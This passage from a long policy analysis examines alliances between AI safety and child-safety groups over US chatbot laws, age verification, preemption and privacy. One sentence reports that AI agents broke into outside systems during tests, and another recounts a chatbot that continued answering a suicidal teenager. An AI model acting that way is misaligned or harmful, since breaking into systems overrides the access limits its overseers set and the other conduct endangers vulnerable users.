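A mixed coalition can also deter some legislators. Love's *Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals* found that Democrats were less likely to cosponsor a bill when the groups behind it were ideologically diverse. NCOSE's signature might therefore reassure a Republican but worry a Democrat. Jesse Crosson, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed about his research with Lorenz and a third colleague, finds that interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to please partisan allies, and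 so lose the broad coalitions they need to pass laws. ARI and Encode took a similar risk when they endorsed a parental supervision bill.

### Which costs have already appeared?

The table lists five possible costs and separates events from forecasts.

| Possible cost | What has happened | What critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust among civil-liberties groups | Three AI safety groups endorsed chatbot bills that EFF opposes | Civil-liberties groups refuse to help with AI safety bills |
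| Identity checks for using AI | A Senate committee and New York's legislators approved age limits for companion chatbots; hackers stole identity documents from checking companies | People must identify themselves to use ordinary assistants |
| Preemption that overrides state laws on catastrophic risk but spares child-safety laws | House members introduced a bill that would do this, and would spare several other kinds of state law too | States lose their laws on advanced AI, and child-safety groups do little about it |
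| Attention drawn away from catastrophic risk | A Senate committee dropped a session on AI to work on child safety | Legislators pass a law for children and consider AI dealt with |
| The charge of using children | Conservative outlets made it after campaigns in Republican states | Parents and Republicans stop trusting AI safety groups |

### Have civil-liberties groups lost trust?

A civil-liberties group might distrust an AI safety group for what it endorses or for how it presents itself. In June 2026, EFF's Buckley described state bans on social media for young people as censorship bills "masquerading" as online safety. People who have spent years fighting such bills hear the words "child safety" as a warning. ARI used them freely in MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, a press release about HB 286. Someone at EFF who read only the headline could easily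 have expected another age-check bill, but HB 286 was mostly about transparency at the largest AI companies.

Some AI safety advocates are uneasy too. In the same online discussion of possible partners, one argued that most campaigning for children's safety does a lot of harm and that its usefulness on AI was a lucky exception. Elsewhere, another worried that alliances that blur different goals tend to backfire.

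So far, allying with child-safety groups seems to have done little damage to AI safety advocates' relations with civil-liberties groups. Fight for the Future opposes the GUARD Act and the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed it, but both signed the mid-2026 letter against the Great American AI Act. EPIC lists the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters of its approach to chatbots. No major civil-liberties group appears to have publicly refused to work with an AI safety organisation because of its child-safety partners. But a group can lose interest quietly, by declining to testify for a bill or not returning a call, and outsiders wouldn't know.

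### Could identity checks become a condition of using AI?

EFF fears that legislators will expand age checks step by step. Buckley recalls that supporters once insisted they only wanted to keep minors away from adult material, and says EFF warned at the time that they would not stop there. Several states are now trying to ban young people from social media altogether. Each expansion is easier once companies have built the system for the previous one.

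Collecting identity documents has already caused harm. In September 2026 Masnick reported that hackers had been able to see every licence scanned by an identity-verification company for more than a year. They had access to 153 million scans, more than 2,000 times as many images as Discord estimated were exposed in its own breach. Masnick concludes that no form of age verification is safe. His conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a cryptographic proof would not have left a licence in the company's files.

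An old idea from economics helps explain why legislators might choose age checks over better rules. Yandle set it out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they can sell alcohol while the bars are shut. These laws also suit regulators, who Yandle argued prefer simple rules that apply to everyone because such rules leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are cheaper to enforce.

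In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, Baptists support a rule on moral grounds and bootleggers support it because they profit from it. In chatbot politics, bereaved parents are the Baptists, and the bootleggers could be companies that sell age checks or AI companies that would rather check ages than submit to an audit. An age limit is much easier to enforce than a rule against manipulating lonely people. Common Sense Media's move from AB 1064 to a joint ballot measure with OpenAI fits the theory fairly well, although the measure kept independent audits alongside age assurance. Futurism's *Open Secrets* goes further and calls the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition a front group for OpenAI.

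Yandle supported his theory with examples rather than a systematic test, and a rule isn't bad merely because a company profits from it. But his theory suggests a danger for AI safety advocates, who may join a campaign hoping the law will require testing, then see one pass that requires only an age check.

AI safety advocates would bear little of the responsibility for most existing proposals. Only one of the GUARD Act's 66 listed supporters is an AI safety group. Weiss calls age assurance "the linchpin" of most rules for children, and Common Sense Media would presumably demand it without Encode's help. Companies are also moving in the same direction on their own. Andrews reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company put safety ahead of "privacy and freedom for teens".

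Legislators can also change course, as California's did in July 2026 when they dropped language from a bill that would have expanded the state's age-gating law. Alajaji (2026) welcomed the decision for EFF in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*. Identity checks for ordinary assistants are still a prediction, and opponents have shown that they can get individual clauses removed.

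### What happened after FOSTA-SESTA?

Civil-liberties groups see FOSTA-SESTA as a precedent for popular bills to protect victims. Congress passed this law against online sex trafficking in 2018, and it is named after the House and Senate bills it combined. The law created an exception to Section 230 and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for the worst cases. Supporters said it would help the police pursue websites used for trafficking, including of minors, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO* (2021).

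The Senate passed the law 97 to 2 over the objections of digital-rights groups. Before the vote, one opponent told the Senate that the law would be ineffective, cause unintended harm and perhaps be unconstitutional (quoted in Above the Law, 2021).

The law required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on some of its results. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) reviewed federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled websites for commercial sex, and searched court records for uses of the new offence. It found at least 11 criminal cases, one of which used the law's aggravated offence. By March 2021 no court had ordered compensation for victims under the law, and a judge had dismissed the only civil claim. Justice Department officials said the law was new and older statutes had worked well.

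GAO also found that many websites had moved overseas and that police had more trouble gathering evidence. Brookings cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers in greater danger, because those who lost the sites they used to advertise and communicate were forced to work on the street. Fight for the Future's *New GAO Report confirms* (2021) called the law a disaster.

The evidence is a little weaker than that, because federal agents seized Backpage, the largest website in the market, five days before the law took effect, and GAO attributed the upheaval to both events. GAO's count also covered only the first three years and left out lawsuits that relied on the new exception to Section 230. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2023, so the warning about its constitutionality has not come true. Still, prosecutors shut down Backpage without the new offence and hardly used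 the offence afterwards. The opponents were largely right about the law's usefulness, and the near-unanimous vote for it did not show whether it would work.

FOSTA-SESTA is an imperfect comparison for chatbot rules. It made websites responsible for what their users posted, and many responded by removing lawful material or closing. A chatbot company is responsible for text that its own product writes, which it has more control over. An age-verification mandate is closer to FOSTA-SESTA, because it also burdens lawful users and may send some of them to foreign services. If AI safety groups help pass such a mandate over EFF's objections and it fails, EFF will have reason to hold that against them.

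### What if preemption spares child-safety laws but not laws on catastrophic risk?

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on catastrophic risk but leave those protecting minors in force, which shows how Congress could divide the allies. The alliance may have helped prompt this exemption. In 2025 child-safety groups showed that they could help defeat a preemption bill, so the sponsor of a new one has good reason to exempt child-safety laws first.

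The child-safety groups may also come to need their AI safety partners less. In March 2026 conservative organisations launched the Alliance for a Better Future, which expected to spend at least $10 million that year on protecting families from AI. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) lists the groups on the coalition's policy council, which include NCOSE and American Principles Project but no AI safety organisation.

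How much AI safety advocates would lose depends on what they got in return. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A final order would last 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and violations could cost a company up to $10 million a day. The largest developers would have to give an independent verifier access to unredacted records at any time. Bullock had called trading state rules for strong federal ones "a very reasonable compromise", though ARI objected that the states would lose their powers years too early.

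Exempting child safety from federal preemption doesn't always protect state child-safety laws. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation counted 19 child-safety bills in the House in late 2025 and found that 11 would have preempted related state laws. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had promised to leave state child-safety laws alone, according to Model Republic. But a commentary from the National Education Policy Center pointed out that the executive order of December 2025 mentioned such laws only in connection with future proposals to Congress. Two months later the White House attacked HB 286, although part of it concerned children. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) accused the administration of breaking its word.

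AI safety advocates can reply that they would be worse off alone. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place. A year later, the sponsors of preemption were offering audits and emergency powers. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, so this drawback, too, is still a prediction.

### Does child safety draw attention away from catastrophic risk?

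In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht accepts that deaths linked to chatbots have created a rare chance to regulate AI, but fears that legislators will waste it on age gates and special modes for children. AI companies have an incentive to encourage this, because they expect a narrow fix to end the pressure for broader rules. An age gate also lets a company shift the blame after the next death, by saying that its system worked and that the child lied or a parent handed over an account.

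Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had a related worry about a patchwork of laws that each address a different risk. He told Transformer that he would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements that cover risks to children along with other risks.

In one clear example of lost attention in Congress, Ted Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation in the summer of 2026 to concentrate on child safety. AI safety advocates may not have lost much, since a bill from Cruz would probably have included preemption.

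Campaigning about children evidently did not crowd out concern about catastrophic risk. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month dominated by debate over whether to slow the development of advanced AI. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic had gone viral, and companies had disclosed that AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. Bullock dates an earlier change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's exceptional ability to carry out cyberattacks.

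But the alliance had not put catastrophic risk on the agenda either. Alarming events seem to have done more to draw public attention to it, which weakens one of the main arguments for the alliance. That attention was also not enough to change the law, because Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September.

Concerns about child safety and AI safety have begun to merge in some places. Lau and colleagues reported that Florida, where much of the AI debate has been about children, tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) covered demands that put preventing catastrophic risk first and also included protection from digital fakes.

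AI safety advocates disagree about whether to seek mass support. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to the climate movement, which made a distant danger tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". Child safety gives some support to both views. It makes the dangers of AI vivid, but a parent frightened by a chatbot may want only an age limit.

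### Are AI safety groups using children to advance another agenda?

In January 2026, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who introduced HB 286 days later. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that Encode and another AI safety group, the Secure AI Project, had hired lobbyists in Nebraska and Tennessee before Republicans there introduced similar bills. The two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska by mid-March. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, which is much more hostile, called the child-safety language in Utah's bill "window dressing" for rules aimed at a few large AI companies.

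Donations and lobbying are ordinary politics and don't reveal anyone's motives. A better test is whether these groups work for children when doing so doesn't advance their other aims. Encode passes this test because it worked on a federal law against deepfake pornography, even though that law does not help prevent a catastrophe. The groups are also open about their wider concerns. The Secure AI Project told the Examiner that it wanted to protect "children and the public from risks of severe harm from advanced AI". When ARI opened a state policy arm in September 2026, it said it would work on frontier risks as well as threats to workers and families, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

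The critics have a stronger case about how the groups advertise. Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) reported that billboards in Salt Lake City said 90% of Utahns supported "AI transparency and child safety legislation". Someone who cares only about children could support that combination, so the number doesn't show what people thought of the rules on severe risks. Combs reported that one FLI advertisement asks whether the next generation will have human friends, teachers and first dates. A viewer would not learn from it that FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence, although FLI says so openly elsewhere.

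Civil-liberties supporters may be especially quick to suspect a hidden agenda. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding, of attracting people with appeals about global poverty while its insiders cared more about existential risk. A campaign that focused on child safety in public but discussed extinction with its donors would fit that accusation well.

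Little evidence suggests that the charge has hurt AI safety groups so far. In its one-sentence memo against HB 286, the White House objected that the bill conflicted with the administration's AI agenda. The memo did not mention Encode or its motives.

### Would civil-liberties groups have supported AI safety bills anyway?

Civil-liberties groups had their own reasons to oppose preemption and would have done so without the alliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) cites a separate argument against the moratorium from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. EFF and the ACLU have opposed preemption without signing the alliance's main letters.

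Their support for laws on advanced AI is much less certain, because some digital-rights groups doubt the premise behind such laws. AlgorithmWatch, a European group, criticises the view that possible human extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", and points to its influence on research funding. People who share this criticism would be wary of AI safety bills even if no child-safety group had endorsed one.

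AI safety advocates and civil-liberties groups could still have cooperated. A law that protects whistleblowers or makes companies publish their safety plans collects no data about users, and it gives the public information that civil-liberties groups often demand from powerful institutions. Some of these groups might have endorsed such a law if AI safety groups had kept away from chatbot bills, but few would probably have campaigned for it. If so, AI safety advocates lost some lukewarm endorsements by joining the alliance, which helped them win the most important vote on state AI laws so far. They would lose more if they helped pass a law requiring identity checks for ordinary chatbots, because groups that are now mostly indifferent to their bills would have a reason to fight those bills.

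## Can a law protect children without identity checks or scanning?

AI safety groups could avoid a fight over identity checks by supporting laws that make chatbots safer without identifying users. Courts can make a company pay for harm its product causes, and regulators can require it to test the product before release, without checking anyone's age. A law that keeps minors away from a product is harder to write this way because the company needs some way to recognise them.

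### Product liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems. This is the kind of law that lets an owner sue the manufacturer of a toaster that catches fire. Under the bill, injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue in federal court.

Someone suing over a chatbot's design would usually have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If a companion chatbot kept a suicidal man talking all night, for example, his family's lawyer might show that the company could have programmed it to drop its character and urge him to call someone. A company could also be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it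 had taken all possible care. Its terms of service couldn't take away users' right to sue.

The act treats minors differently in one respect. Companies needn't warn users about obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18. A judge would apply this rule after the harm, when the victim's age was known, so companies wouldn't have to check users' ages in advance.

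EPIC's model state law, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), is stricter. It would make a company liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, however careful the company had been and even if the chatbot had no defect. Read literally, it could cover a man who burned his hand while following a chatbot's recipe. Courts would probably look for a limit, but EFF's fear of heavy penalties under vague rules is somewhat justified here.

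The AI LEAD Act would be more useful than the model bill against large-scale harm. It covers all AI systems, and its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". It also doesn't restrict claims to users, so the victims of an attack that someone planned with an AI system's help might be able to sue its developer. The model bill's liability clause covers only injuries to users, although the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed that bill.

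Child-safety groups support product liability but don't necessarily see it as a substitute for age checks. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* asks supporters to back both the GUARD Act, for its age verification and other specific rules, and the AI LEAD Act, for holding companies accountable when they ignore safety.

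Liability also has limits. A family can sue only after the harm has happened. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so a company can argue that its chatbot wasn't responsible. The National Law Review points out that the AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which could raise constitutional objections. A company might also respond by excluding teenagers, but it would gain less from this than under a law that only penalised harm to minors, because adults could still sue.

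### Testing before release

Researchers can test how a chatbot treats children without involving real children, identifying users or reading strangers' messages. *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026), from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes an investigation that used accounts posing as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave harmful responses in 53% of 1,200 conversations, including advice about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs.

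From July 2027, California's SB 1119 will require companies to assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Independent auditors must also examine whether the company complies with the law, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

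The law has unusually broad support. Common Sense Media and Encode backed the bill, though Encode wanted a stronger version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, offered its support if legislators extended the protections to adults and required audits every two years instead of annually. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the burden on companies. OpenAI supported the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September, according to Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. By then OpenAI and Common Sense Media had halted their joint ballot measure, which other child-safety groups had criticised for its loopholes.

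The public may learn little from the audits, because California's attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. EPIC's model bill would make companies publish their risk assessments at least quarterly. Publication lets outsiders check the assessments, but companies may be less candid about their failures if competitors and lawyers can read about them.

Tests also miss rare failures. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,200 conversations has only about an 11% chance of catching it. A service that holds a million similar conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. Companies therefore need to watch for problems after release. An earlier version of SB 1119 required risk assessments to consider data from actual use, which could mean analysing children's real conversations.

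### Self-harm protocols and incident reports

SB 1119 replaces the special rules for known minors in California's SB 243 but keeps its self-harm protocol, which covers users of every age. Eight other states have taken similar approaches, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). ITIF opposes most restrictions on chatbots but favours these protocols. They require no identity check, but the company's software must scan conversations for suicidal messages before the chatbot can suggest a helpline.

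SB 1119 goes further for minors. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the company must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or if it knows the child has already self-harmed. An earlier version would have required notice by default when a child with a linked account faced a substantial risk of any "covered harm", which included severe emotional harm. The final requirement is narrower, but it is still based on the assumption that a parent is the right person to tell.

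It also isn't enough for a chatbot to recognise the danger. According to the complaint in the Raine case, ChatGPT told Adam in their last exchange that it knew what he was asking, and it continued to answer. A helpline number would not have corrected that failure. SB 1119 would have addressed it more directly, because it also makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

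Incident reporting can intrude less on privacy because it concerns the product's failures, not the user's identity. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention annual figures that include how often they referred users to crisis services, with no personal information. SB 1119 adds a mechanism for reporting incidents. A regulator who receives ten reports of the same failure can recognise a defect that each family might take for an isolated event. AI safety advocates want similar systems for accidents with advanced models, for much the same reason.

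However, people can report only what they notice, and many parents never see their children's conversations. A report about a defective product also wouldn't necessarily stop a dangerous user. The Assembly committee describes the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted the police. After such an attack, legislators may demand that companies report users as well as their own failures, which would revive the dispute over monitoring.

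### Design and privacy rules for all ages

A company that gives everyone the same protection doesn't need to know who is a minor. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* would have let companies choose between checking ages and applying most of the child protections to all users. The version that passed lists age assurance as mandatory, so the second option seems to have been removed. Keeping it would have let a cautious company avoid collecting ages.

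EPIC's model bill only partly avoids the problem. Every user would get an hourly reminder that the chatbot isn't human, and companies couldn't use anyone's conversations to target advertising. But the rules on harmful design apply only if the company "knows or should know" that the user is under 18, in which case it must disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of a suicide attempt, emotional dependence or compulsive use. EFF expects this kind of knowledge standard to lead to age checks.

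Another clause would require a parent's consent before a company processed a known minor's conversations. Each state could decide whether this applies below 13 or below 18. Since a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, a state that chose 18 would in effect require parental consent for known teenagers to use any chatbot. Civil-liberties groups that prefer EPIC's bill to the CHATBOT Act have reason to read this clause carefully.

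The simplest solution would be to apply the design rules to adults too, but adults may want some of the features that worry child-safety groups, such as flattery. The Assembly committee cites a study in *Science* in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel. ITIF argues that nobody can define flattery precisely enough to regulate it, and points to research in the same journal showing that users prefer flattering chatbots. That preference suggests many adults would resent a law against flattery, though it doesn't make flattery harmless.

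Courts might also object. The committee's staff argue that the government can restrict what an AI system writes on its own, because no human has chosen the words. They rely partly on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that technology may weaken the link between an algorithm's output and a person's right to speak. If courts disagree, a rule that limits what adults can read will be harder to defend than one that covers only children, so the approach that best protects privacy may be the most vulnerable in court. EPIC, which has its own First Amendment concerns, urged Maryland legislators to amend a chatbot bill to reduce the risk that judges would strike it down.

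EFF and the ACLU oppose a general duty of care, like the one in the Senate's version of KOSA, when it could lead companies to remove lawful speech. ITIF likewise expects nervous companies to make it harder to find help with eating disorders, suicide or sexuality. CCDH replies that KOSA concerns how platforms design their products, not what people may say. That distinction is fairly clear for a feature such as autoplay but much less clear for a chatbot, because the product consists mostly of words. If a girl asks how to help a friend who has stopped eating, a company worried about lawsuits may find it safest for its chatbot to refuse to discuss the subject. A specific rule against encouraging self-harm gives the company less reason to do this than a broad duty to prevent anxiety or depression.

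Data-privacy rules come closest to satisfying both camps. EPIC's model bill would bar companies from selling conversations, training models on minors' messages, or training them on adults' messages without consent. It would also require police to get a wiretap warrant to obtain a conversation. EFF's *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* (2026) proposes a privacy law for all ages as an alternative to age checks. CCDH supports limits on the use of children's data. ITIF objects that restricting targeted advertising would deprive free services of income, but that dispute is more with industry than between the two camps.

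Privacy can still conflict with accountability. The June version of SB 1119 would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent consented to longer storage. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation describes a mother who learned that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her son to hurt himself only when she recovered the messages from his phone. Quick deletion protects a teenager's secrets but can destroy the evidence a family needs to sue. EPIC's bill would let companies keep conversations for up to five years, which is enough time for most lawsuits but would also let companies build the sort of archive that EFF fears.

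### California's age signal

Some supporters of privacy and design rules also want to keep minors off companion chatbots, which those rules do not do. According to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions*, a coalition that included Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America recommended that only adults have access to chatbots that build relationships with users, and that companies enforce this with "reasonable" age verification. Fairplay and the Consumer Federation also helped write the model bill, so they evidently think an age limit is still needed alongside it.

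California's Digital Age Assurance Act, or AB 1043, offers a way to tell app developers a user's age range without an identity document. From January 2027, whoever sets up an account on a new phone or computer must enter the main user's age or birth date. The operating system turns this into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket but doesn't receive a name or birth date.

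Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains that nobody has to verify the age the account holder enters. Developers must still treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless they have "clear and convincing information" that it is wrong. Under the law as legislators amended it this year, companies face penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, according to CalMatters' *AB 1856* (2026). A company that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable if the signal is wrong.

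SB 1119 relies on this system to identify minors. CalChamber (2026) welcomed that decision because companies wouldn't have to build a second system to estimate ages. Child-safety groups benefit because companies can't stay deliberately ignorant of a user's age. A company that receives a signal for a 15-year-old can't claim it thought she was an adult.

EFF objects that developers will exclude young people from apps they have a right to use, that the system works badly when a family shares a device, and that such systems are easy to evade. In July 2026, EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after legislators removed a plan to extend the signal to browsers and websites. But Alajaji (2026), in *A.B. 1856*, repeated EFF's view that "No one should have to provide or verify their age to access the internet."

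ITIF proposes a less demanding version, in which parents could choose to mark a device as a child's and adults would have nothing to declare. But a child whose parents never turned on the setting would be treated as an adult, whereas California at least makes every account holder answer the question about age.

### One companion app under three laws

Wren is a hypothetical app whose characters remember past conversations, profess love and send messages such as "I miss you" when a user stays away. Maya, who is 15, wants to use it. So does Tom, a 60-year-old widower with no passport and an expired driving licence. The company has 12 employees and earns most of its money from subscriptions.

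First, suppose a state restricts the harmful features for everyone. Wren's characters may no longer simulate romance or make users feel guilty for leaving. Maya downloads the app without stating her age. A character asks about her day, but it won't call itself her boyfriend, and it suggests a helpline if she mentions hurting herself. Tom doesn't need identity documents, but he loses the romantic character he has talked to since his wife died. The company doesn't collect ages, but it has to rewrite its product and may lose many subscribers, so it has a strong reason to challenge the law in court.

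This approach doesn't stop Maya from becoming attached to a merely friendly character. If legislators think friendship with a chatbot is itself harmful to a 15-year-old, they would have to forbid it for Tom as well. Few adults would accept that, and a court might not either.

Now suppose the state bans companions for minors and uses California's age signal to enforce the ban. If Maya's mother set up her phone and entered the right birth date, Wren receives a signal that the user is between 13 and 15 and blocks her. If Maya set up the phone herself and claimed to be 30, she gets in. She might also avoid the signal by using a chatbot in a web browser instead of its app, because legislators left ordinary websites out of the system.

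Tom states his age once and has no further trouble, unless he uses a tablet that his daughter set up for a teenager. Wren would then block him, and the law forbids the company from prompting him to correct the age. The company receives only an age bracket, so it has no identity documents for thieves to steal. A harder problem arises if Maya, whose phone identifies her as an adult, mentions her tenth-grade homework. The law doesn't make clear whether such a remark is "clear and convincing information". To be safe, the company might still scan conversations for similar clues.

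In the third version, the state requires age verification only for apps like Wren that offer simulated relationships. Wren hires a firm that scans faces and asks for a document when the result is uncertain. Maya probably fails the scan and has no document. She can ask an older cousin to pass the check for her or look for a foreign app that doesn't check ages. Tom is old enough to pass the face scan easily, but he loses access if the law accepts only documents and records based on them. A 20-year-old without papers is worse off than Tom because the scan may mistake her for a minor. The company pays for every check and depends on its contractor to delete the images, but it has a good defence if a teenager deceives it.

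The SAFE KIDS Act, a federal bill from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, suggests a milder form of verification. Companies would estimate ages or use reliable signals, and would treat unverified users as children, according to *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* from Curtis's office. If Wren offered a restricted version under such a law, both Maya and Tom could use it without proving anything, and only adults who wanted the romantic characters would need a check. This would work for a law that makes companions safer for minors, but it wouldn't satisfy groups that want to keep minors off companions altogether.

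The age signal is the least intrusive way to enforce a ban, but it depends on whoever sets up the phone answering honestly. It would protect children with attentive parents better than children left to set up their own phones, who may need the protection more. Verification would probably stop more of these children, but it would also burden adults more. It is therefore easier to justify for an app that sells simulated romance than for a general-purpose assistant, where far more adults would face a check and many teenagers would lose a useful tool.

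A legislature could combine the approaches by banning all chatbots from encouraging self-harm, using the device signal to apply other protections for teenagers, and requiring verification only for sexual or romantic companions. EFF would still oppose the signal and the verification. EPIC might accept more of this if the law strictly limited the data companies could keep.

The table shows the main positions on each provision. Where a group has supported a whole bill, it may not favour every clause.

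| Provision | Must the company identify minors? | AI safety advocates | Child-safety groups | Civil-liberties groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | No | Alliance for Secure AI endorsed EPIC's model bill | Favour | EPIC favours; EFF fears heavy penalties under vague rules |
| Testing and audits | No | Favour; Encode backed SB 1119 | Favour | EPIC favours testing; Oakland Privacy wanted less frequent audits |
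| Self-harm protocol for every user | No, unless it includes alerts to parents | Encode backed SB 1119, which adds to California's protocol | Favour | Wary of alerts to parents or police |
| Design limits for all ages | No | No common position | Favour limits, but often only for minors | Oakland Privacy favours; EFF objects to some as limits on speech |
| Data-privacy rules for all ages | No | Alliance for Secure AI endorsed EPIC's model bill | Favour, at least for minors | Favour |
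| Incident reporting | No | Favour | Common Sense Media backed SB 1119, which requires it | No common position |
| General duty of care towards minors | Often | No common position | Favour | EFF and ACLU oppose if it threatens lawful speech |
| Self-declared device signal | Yes | Encode backed SB 1119, which uses it | Common Sense Media backed SB 1119, which uses it | EFF opposes |
| Age verification for companions | Yes | Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the GUARD Act; no common position | Mostly favour | EFF and Fight for the Future oppose |

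## How have organisations worked with both camps?

NCOSE and the Alliance for Secure AI both endorsed the chatbot bill that EPIC helped write, so an organisation can evidently work with both sides of the dispute over age checks. An AI safety group could try to do this by working with partners only on preemption, committing fully to the child-safety coalition, staying neutral on age checks, or endorsing child-safety bills only on stated privacy conditions. In practice organisations mix these strategies, and no AI safety group is a clear example of staying neutral or setting privacy conditions.

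### Working together on preemption alone

FLI comes closest to this strategy. It signed joint letters against preemption in 2025 and 2026, but the sponsors of the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act do not list it as a supporter of either bill. By signing alongside NCOSE, FLI committed itself only to the view that states should be able to regulate AI.

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, has organised much of this cooperation from the civil-liberties side. Its *250+ Orgs to Congress* announced a letter against adding preemption to the defence bill. The letter's signatories included the browser maker Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Friends of the Earth, and they could sign without taking a position on age checks.

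Demand Progress is on neither list of chatbot-bill supporters, and it opposed the KIDS Act. The group objected in *So-Called “Kids Safety” Bill Guts State Safety Laws to Protect Big Tech* that the bill would override stronger state laws and leave out major online harms to children. The ACLU opposed the same bill over privacy and censorship concerns. To win over both groups, a sponsor would have had to make quite different changes for each.

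A single-issue group can prepare for a bargain by stating in advance what it will not trade. In December 2025, whistleblower organisations and individuals including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo signed a letter supporting a federal bill to protect AI company employees who report dangers. The letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), also said that such protection "must never be traded for preemption". Many whistleblower laws protect employees who report a violation of some other law, so if Congress overrode the state AI laws, employees would have fewer violations to report and the new federal protection would be less useful. ARI and Encode left themselves more room to bargain when they praised Blackburn's draft, which combined preemption with measures they wanted.

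This strategy fails when Congress puts preemption and child safety in the same bill. In December 2025, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns against large technology companies, accused House Republicans of offering a "toxic and toothless" KOSA to win a permanent ban on state AI laws. AI safety and civil-liberties groups could both easily oppose that combination.

The opposite combination would be harder for them. Suppose the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, guaranteed that states could keep their AI laws but also included the GUARD Act's age checks. NCOSE would probably urge members to vote for it and EFF would urge them to vote against it, although both had opposed preemption. An AI safety group could praise one clause and criticise the other, but members would have to vote on the whole bill and would want to know which way the group hoped they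 would vote.

Even a guarantee to preserve state laws could divide the partners. Trahan's November proposal would preserve state laws that are more protective than federal law, and Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide which laws qualify. Her bill concerns developers of advanced models, a subject on which the camps have little disagreement. But if Congress applied the same test to chatbots, NCOSE would consider a state law with strict age verification more protective, while EFF would consider it less protective.

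### Committing fully to the child-safety coalition

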